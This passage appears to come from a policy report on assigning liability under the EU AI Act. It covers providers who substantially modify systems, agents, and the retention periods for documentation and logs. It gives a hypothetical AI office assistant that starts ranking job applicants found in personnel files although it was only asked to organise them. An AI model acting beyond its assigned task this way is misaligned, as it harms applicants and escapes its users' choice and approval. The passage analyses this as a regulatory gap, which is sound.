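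Assigning responsibility requires knowing who changed a system and who could have prevented the harm. The AI Act partly addresses this by making whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, with a provider's duties. The same applies to a company that uses a general-purpose AI system to build a tool for filtering job applicants.

The rule works less well for agents. Suppose an AI office assistant is told to organise the personnel department's files and starts ranking the job applicants it finds there, although nobody chose to use it for recruitment. CERRE thinks the current rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and that regulators may need to give more guidance. A role-based ladder would help show whether the user had a chance to approve the ranking, and a property-based one would help show whether the assistant might have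 changed since its last test, but neither would identify who should pay.

Courts would also need evidence of what the system was like at the time. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years, but they generally need to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months. The documentation might be enough to reconstruct what happened with a fixed system, but if the system learns, an investigator who arrived after seven months might find a full description of the update rule and no record of what the system had learned.
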